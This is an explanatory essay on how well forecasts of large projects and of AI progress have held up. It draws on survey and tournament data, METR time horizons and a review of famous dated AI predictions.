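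People underestimate how long work will take even when they gain nothing by it, as the students did, but companies also have investors to impress. Tesla's shares trade at about 196 times the profit analysts expect for 2027, and Ehsan argues that investors have already priced in Musk's timeline. The penalty for being wrong is small. In 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's self-driving dates, accepting that such statements were "corporate puffery". Musk admitted that year that he tends to be "a little optimistic" about dates, but we can't tell from outside how many of his predictions were sincere.

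Driving also involves many situations that are each rare but together happen all the time, such as the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm first. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but that day the cars met more than 7,000 dead lights and sent more requests than staff could handle, and stopped Waymos blocked intersections.

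A good demonstration can be misleading because it usually misses rare cases. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, and a company wants to reduce that to one every 500,000 miles, roughly how often American drivers have a crash that police record. Mistakes have to become 5,000 times rarer, which takes a little over twelve halvings. If each halving takes six months, the company needs about six more years, even though passengers on a short test ride would already be unlikely to see a serious mistake.

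Proving that a car is safe takes longer still. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To be 95% sure that its driverless cars do at least as well, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, published that figure in 2016, the year Ford and Lyft made their promises. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Waymo's total in mid-2026 was almost exactly 275 million miles.

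Regulation delays some projects. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and France's nuclear regulator halted part of ITER's assembly in 2022. But regulation can't explain most of Tesla's delay, though Musk usually names it as the main uncertainty. Waymo has operated for years under the rules of several American states, while Tesla's software still needed a person watching it.

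Supply problems matter more for fusion, because ITER's partners each make different parts of a machine that nobody has built before. In 2022 ITER found cracked pipes in its heat shields and sections of the reactor vessel that didn't fit together accurately enough, and repairs took years.

### Flyvbjerg's data on overruns

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that 48% came in on budget or better. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their backers had promised. The average cost overrun, after inflation, varies a great deal by type of project:

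| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |

Flyvbjerg thinks the best projects repeat one small unit many times. Workers building a solar farm install the same kind of panel thousands of times and get better at it. A nuclear plant is closer to a single huge unit, so mistakes are expensive, and the next plant often has a different design. This matches the cost records, in which solar follows Wright's law and nuclear power mostly doesn't.

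Rockets show the same contrast. By the start of 2026 SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 582 times, up from 46 eight years earlier. Brooks says he didn't foresee this. Over the same period SpaceX's new and much larger rocket, Starship, fell far behind the dates Musk had given.

A 2014 study of 245 large dams by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that eight in ten were late, and that the dams took 44% longer than planned on average. At that rate, a dam planned to take ten years would take over fourteen.

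### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects a plan using the results of similar past projects. The forecaster doesn't try to guess what will go wrong. A tram line in Edinburgh was one of the first cases, in 2004. The steps were:

1. Find a group of similar finished projects, called the reference class. Reviewers of the tram plan used 46 rail projects.
2. Work out how far each project exceeded its estimate, and put the results in order. Half of the rail projects had overrun by 40% or less, and 80% by 57% or less.
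3. Choose how much risk of overrunning is acceptable, and raise the estimate to match. The tram's basic estimate was £255 million. For an even chance of staying within budget, the figure is 255 × 1.40 = £357 million. For an 80% chance, it is 255 × 1.57 = £400 million.

The tram's promoters had added 25% for unexpected costs, bringing the budget to about £320 million. Judging by similar past projects, that gave them less than an even chance of staying within budget.

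The outcome isn't a proper test of the correction because the city changed the plan, merging parts of two lines into one shorter route. The route opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, 42% over the £545 million budget. That overrun falls between the two corrections, but the full route would have cost more.

The same steps work for dates, with timing ratios in place of cost overruns. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on construction projects and found that it forecast both cost and duration better than two standard methods, especially when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

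The hardest part of reference class forecasting is choosing which past projects to compare with. Someone checking Ford's 2016 promise of a self-driving car by 2021 could have compared it with earlier new car models, which usually take a few years, and found the date reasonable. Comparing it with earlier attempts to build a self-driving car, which went back decades, would have made the date look absurd. The method has no rule for choosing between these comparisons, so a forecaster who already has a date in mind can pick the one that supports it.

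Reference classes usually contain only finished projects, so they exclude cases like Argo AI and Cruise, whose owners gave up. A correction based on these classes will be too small for a technology that may never arrive.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, have criticised Flyvbjerg's figures because the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose politicians announce a bridge at £200 million, sign a contract for £260 million and finally pay £290 million. The overrun is 45% from the announcement and 12% from the contract. Flyvbjerg measures from the estimate at the decision to build, and replies that politicians approved the project on that estimate. This is the right baseline for judging promises, but anyone who applies his percentages to a later, more detailed estimate will add too much to it.

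Corrections can also cause some of the extra cost or delay they allow for. If builders know that a budget includes an extra 57%, they have less reason to save money, and a team with a generous deadline may take all the time allowed.

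## How well have surveys and tournaments predicted AI progress?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments have covered AI since 2016, and on most of the questions that have come due, AI moved faster than the typical participant expected. These forecasts avoid many of the problems with the dates executives gave for driverless cars and fusion plants. The executives had something to sell, and almost none of their dates came with a probability. Survey and tournament organisers put the same precisely worded question to many people, usually ask for probabilities, and decide in advance how they will grade the answers.

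### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The table compares six of their median forecasts with what happened.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened | Timing ratio |
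|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | An AI beat top professionals in 2019 | 0.9 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | about 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 | at least 1.5 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | about 2024 | 2021 | 0.6 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | about 2026 | 2022 or 2023 | 0.7 |
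| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | about 2050 | 2025 | 0.3 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | about 2060 | Arguably 2026 | 0.2 |

The last row is the most debatable. AI systems settled many open problems in 2026, but people had posed most of them, and Grace's wording also required the AI to come up with the theorems.

Later respondents didn't always take recent progress into account. When Grace's team surveyed 738 researchers in 2022, programmers were already using AI tools to write simple Python code. The researchers expected AI to be able to do this in about 2027, three years later than the 2016 group had predicted.

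The team also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 50% date of 2047 from the third round, in which 2,778 researchers answered almost the same questions in October 2023. The date had moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the change may come from who answered, because Grace's team had widened the survey from two conferences and journals to six.

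Nobody can check the 2047 date yet, but there are reasons to distrust its precision. When Grace's team asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation too.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, raises the further problem that a survey's result can depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves, and they have to choose a method for each step. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 40%. The mean is 60%, so the group's 50% date falls before 2047. The median is 45%, which puts the date after 2047.

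A fourth survey, in December 2024, drew more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), their median date for AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It took less than two years instead of the expected 29 or so, a timing ratio of 0.06. A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so one early arrival doesn't prove that the respondents were overconfident, but it fits the pattern of the two maths forecasts from 2016.

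### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI score as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

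Steinhardt (2022) graded the first year of forecasts in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. On MATH, a set of competition problems his own group compiled, the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image recognition withstands deliberate attempts to fool it.

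The MATH score came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on the day the question closed. If Google had waited one more day, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single date is a crude test of a forecast when benchmark scores move in jumps. This forecast was still poor, because it left almost no room for a jump.

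The misses don't seem to be just the result of poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he didn't think it explained his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to estimate the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the range. They gave about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%. Steinhardt admitted that he would have done worse than the contestants, and he thinks the median machine-learning researcher would have too. In 2021 he had been surprised that the contestants expected a MATH score of over 50% by 2025, a level AI reached three years early.

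Some forecasters did better the next year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. One participant suspected that poorly informed forecasters had stayed too close to the current score because Hypermind plotted it.

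Steinhardt reached his forecast by listing the ways models might improve and estimating how much each would add. Most of those improvements happened, but he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. About half were superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts who worked in the fields the questions covered. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to FRI's announcement of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion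 Tournament*.

Four of them were about AI scores. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
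| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four. The error was still large for the superforecasters, whose forecasts implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four happening, compared with 8.6% for the experts.

Steinhardt found signs that the superforecasters had first made their forecasts without knowing Minerva's result. In the first stage, they put only a 5% chance on the MATH score exceeding 55% in 2024, and they raised their forecasts after the result became known. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva sooner.

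Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million) and the experts 60 times (0.60 million). In both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore reflect general optimism about their own field as well as knowledge.

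Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely move, which suit such formulas. The no-change formula must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, probably enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

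FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views to trust on long-run dangers such as human extinction by 2100, but all the correlations between accuracy and those views were close to zero. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it covered 38 questions over three years, and only a few of them were about AI. More questions can be scored in 2030.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

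AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They expected much faster progress than the researchers Grace surveyed.

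The fifth column below is the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, so 1 means AI moved exactly as fast as forecast. Respondents could also give an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the result.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ forecast change | Coverage of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
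| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 | 73% |

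Of about 900 ranges, 77% contained the result, very close to the 80% that respondents intended. Specialists asked about energy costs and ordinary people asked about the Nile did far worse. Fewer than half of the respondents filled in a range, though, and those who did were probably keener than the rest. The OSWorld figure may also be a little generous, because Epoch AI first graded that question with a result of 66.3%.

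Lucky timing helped the survey's forecasts on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. The survey form also gave an outdated starting figure, based partly on data from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only about a fifth of the error. Respondents overestimated public concern, and some expected alarm over jobs and safety that didn't come in 2025.

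The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. OpenAI also raised its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. Respondents had put the chances of those increases at 60% and 65%.

In one round of AI forecasting, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project reported in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to the next round, that three of its own staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They are known for a much more aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*, and the two who placed highest did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress.

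### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people over time. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's launch announcement, describes a three-year project with new questions every month. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

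At launch, FRI misreported the answers to one survey question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later pick each description. FRI presented the answers as the probabilities of each scenario, but the two can be very different. Someone who is 95% sure that progress will be slow might still expect 30% of the panel to call it something else. FRI corrected its report after readers spotted the mistake.

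Several of the panel's near-term forecasts have already fallen behind events.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

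The results in the table come from Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and is a member of the panel. He had predicted faster progress than most of the panel, so he has some interest in showing that the others' forecasts were too slow. But his own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

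The programming forecast came from a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. FRI's post on it, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts had expected that score five years later. A reader of the post pointed out that the latest set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five of them. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. Each problem is worth about seven points, which makes the score hard to forecast precisely, but the small number of problems can't explain an error of years.

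The white paper also reports a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so about a year after the panel began. That outcome is consistent with a 60% forecast, but the panel presumably spread most of its probability over the 2030s. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel a question from the first survey again: how important will AI be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to farming? FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases are small, but the superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved more.

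### METR's time horizon in 2026

The panel's clearest miss was on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then runs each AI on every task several times. It fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 80%. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people three hours, which the AI may finish much sooner.

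When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days the longest horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year, and had passed the public's forecast.

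The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons in METR's original data doubled every four months. At that pace, horizons would have grown from 3.1 hours to eight in about five and a half months, by autumn 2026.

The measurements are too rough for the difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours to mean much. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that varying the assumptions about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 3.1 hours might really be 1.3 or 7.1. METR warns that measurements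 above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, had the same trouble forecasting the 50% horizon, which METR measures in the same way. In January 2026 the record was about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026), the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours by December. Progress seemed to have sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was clearly too low.

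She also made ten predictions about specific tasks, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and five with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her grades in mid-August:

- Of the 80% group, AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a passable simple video game. A coherent four-minute film was close, and organising a child's birthday party was unclear.
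- Of the 20% group, AI had arguably produced mathematics fit for a top journal. It hadn't planned a wedding, made a festival-quality short film, written an excellent text game or mastered a difficult card game.

Cotra concludes that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look better than that suggests. If she is well calibrated, about four predictions in the first group and one in the second should come true by the end of the year. By August, roughly three in the first group and one in the second had. She did most of the grading with the help of AI models, and several verdicts are close calls.

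The AI Digest survey for 2026 won't resolve until the end of December. One of its questions is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon during the year. In March, the odds on a Manifold betting market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, implied a median of just under four months.

### When would AI match the superforecasters?

LEAP has also asked when AI will be better at forecasting than the forecasters. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. ForecastBench uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty.

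In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems had matched the superforecasters, within statistical error. A system from Cassi AI scored better than the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so.

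The milestone requires AI to beat people, and FRI thinks its results fit parity better than a lead. The human scores also date from 2024, so FRI has to adjust for people and machines having answered different questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable as the scores get older. Even so, within five months AI came close to a milestone that the median expert had placed four years away.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had warned against reading too much into such a result. Many superforecasters who gave early dates also thought the test favoured machines, because it has many questions about weather, sport and finance. New systems enter constantly, so one might come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but these are fair objections. In February it also reported that superforecasters were almost 50% more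 accurate than the best AI on market questions. That lead had disappeared by July.

A second test had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

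People who extrapolated the trend did better than the panel's median. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that they had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By November Alexander considered it settled that AI had done so on ordinary questions, but not on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

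### The error from 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead have improved a lot. In 2021 Steinhardt's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 points in a year, but the scores rose by 43.4 points, about seven and a half times as much. On the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the actual rise was between 0.8 and 1.7 times the forecast rise.

But the improvement depended on who was answering. The AI Digest respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The LEAP panel has distinguished scientists and selected superforecasters, while the AI Digest group was mostly junior people who followed AI closely and had high expectations for it. Those expectations helped their forecasts because progress was fast, and would have hurt them if it had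 been slow.

Todd attributes his errors partly to forecasting something between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress would last. Cotra did much the same. The choice of trend makes a large difference within a year. Starting from a horizon of five hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, and a doubling time of four months gives 40. Todd also thinks he misread how scores move. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain at a low score can reflect fast improvement.

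Forecasts have improved less where there is no benchmark to extrapolate. The respondents who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 were off by a factor of almost two on revenue and three on public concern. Progress on open maths problems surprised nearly everyone.

Some abilities are also hard to score. METR added tasks that call for judgement to its latest tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). For one task, METR's staff asked AI models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Forecasters have no past rate of improvement on this kind of work to extrapolate from.

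## How have the boldest dated predictions about AI turned out?

Most participants in AI surveys and tournaments expected slower progress than occurred. But the best-remembered AI predictions came from individuals who named an early date, and most of those predictions failed. Much of the contradiction comes from how people choose which predictions to check.

### Chess, theorems and thinking machines

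In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". According to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

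| Prediction | Made | Due | What happened | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1958 | 1968 | 1996 or 2026, depending on "important" | 3.8 or 6.8 |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not met | at least 3.0 |
| Minsky: researchers largely solve AI within a generation | 1967 | about 1997 | Not met on most readings | at least 2.0 |
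| Minsky (disputed quotation): a machine as intelligent as an average person | 1970 | 1978 | Not met in full | at least 7.0 |
| Moravec: a $10 million computer matches the brain's computing power | 1988 | 2010 | 2003 | 0.7 |
| Moravec: a $1,000 computer does so | 1988 | 2030 | about 2020 | 0.8 |

The prediction about a theorem could count as late or very late, depending on how important the theorem has to be. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though few mathematicians would call it important. A stricter grader would count the prediction as fulfilled only in September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

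Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty-one years later, they still can't. If this prediction is late by the same proportion as the one about chess, it will come true in about 2043.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave a vaguer deadline of "within a generation" in 1967. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being that could read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Today's AI systems can discuss Shakespeare better than most people, but no robot can walk into an unfamiliar garage and grease a car.

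In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain does about 10 trillion calculations a second, then extended the trend of falling computing prices to predict when machines would match it. Virginia Tech built a computer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars were faster by about 2020, both earlier than he had expected. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. His success with hardware only weakly supports that date, because cheap computing turned out not to be enough to build such a robot.

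The famous failures also give a distorted picture of what AI researchers believed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and most did not expect it by 2014. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy because people often cite the field's past hype as a reason to distrust its current forecasts. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it.

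### Was human-level AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years from when they were speaking. The predictions contradicted each other a great deal. They found that expert predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as past predictions that had already failed.

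Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* People still wrongly cite the finding as evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about dates. Armstrong and colleagues repeated in 2014 that experts judge AI timelines poorly. The contradictions between predictions and the failed dates still support that claim, but the comparison with non-experts does not.

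The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years away doesn't depend on the error. When predicted dates stay twenty years away as the decades pass, predictors seem to be ignoring evidence, or choosing dates near enough to be interesting but too far off to embarrass them. AI Impacts treats the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence that new information hardly affects predictions.

But a sensible person could also keep saying that AI is twenty years away. Suppose someone in 1960 thought AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of its arriving within twenty years would then be 1 − 0.966^20, or 50%. As long as AI hadn't arrived and the estimate stayed at 3.4%, the median date would remain twenty years away. But the estimate should fall as the wait gets longer, because if 3.4% had been right, there would have been only about a one in eight chance of AI not arriving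 by 2020.

A forecast that always puts human-level AI twenty years away will eventually be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the forecast "in twenty years" has a timing ratio of 3.5 if made in 1960 and 1.0 if made in 2010. The repeated failures show that always predicting twenty years is uninformative, but they don't show that the latest date is too early.

### Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman

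The recent claims have shorter deadlines, so several have already come due.

| Claim | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Missed in 2021, disputed in 2026 |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed in general, late or nearly on time at his own company |
| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
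| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Impossible to fail as worded |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's claim about radiologists as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That increase tests his advice to stop training radiologists rather than his forecast.

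In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) graded this "not even close", citing figures of more than 25% from Google and around 30% from Microsoft. But those figures dated from late 2024 and April 2025, so neither shows how much code AI was writing when the six months ended in September 2025. In October 2025 Google said AI was generating nearly half of its code, still far below 90%.

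The verdict changes if only Anthropic's code counts. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had already come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers, but outsiders couldn't check this. A year later, Infobae reported that Anthropic had said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The prediction therefore came true at Anthropic after between seven and 18 months, a timing ratio of 1.2 to 3.0.

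One company can make little difference to the total. If firms where AI writes 90% of the code produced 2% of the world's code, and AI wrote 40% everywhere else, the overall share would be 41%. Companies also count AI-written code differently. One may include every line an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool, and another only changes that an AI agent made from start to finish. Amodei was talking about the economy and jobs, so his audience would have taken "code" to mean code in general. On that reading he was wrong, though by less than his critics' figures implied.

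Elon Musk has given several dates for when AI will be smarter than people. In April 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an unsigned tracker, lists a November 2024 statement that moved the date to 2026, but Gizmodo reports that he was still giving the end of 2025 in late 2024. At the end of 2025, no AI was better than the best people at everything. A few months later, METR's staff still judged that none of the AI tests designed by AI models were useful.

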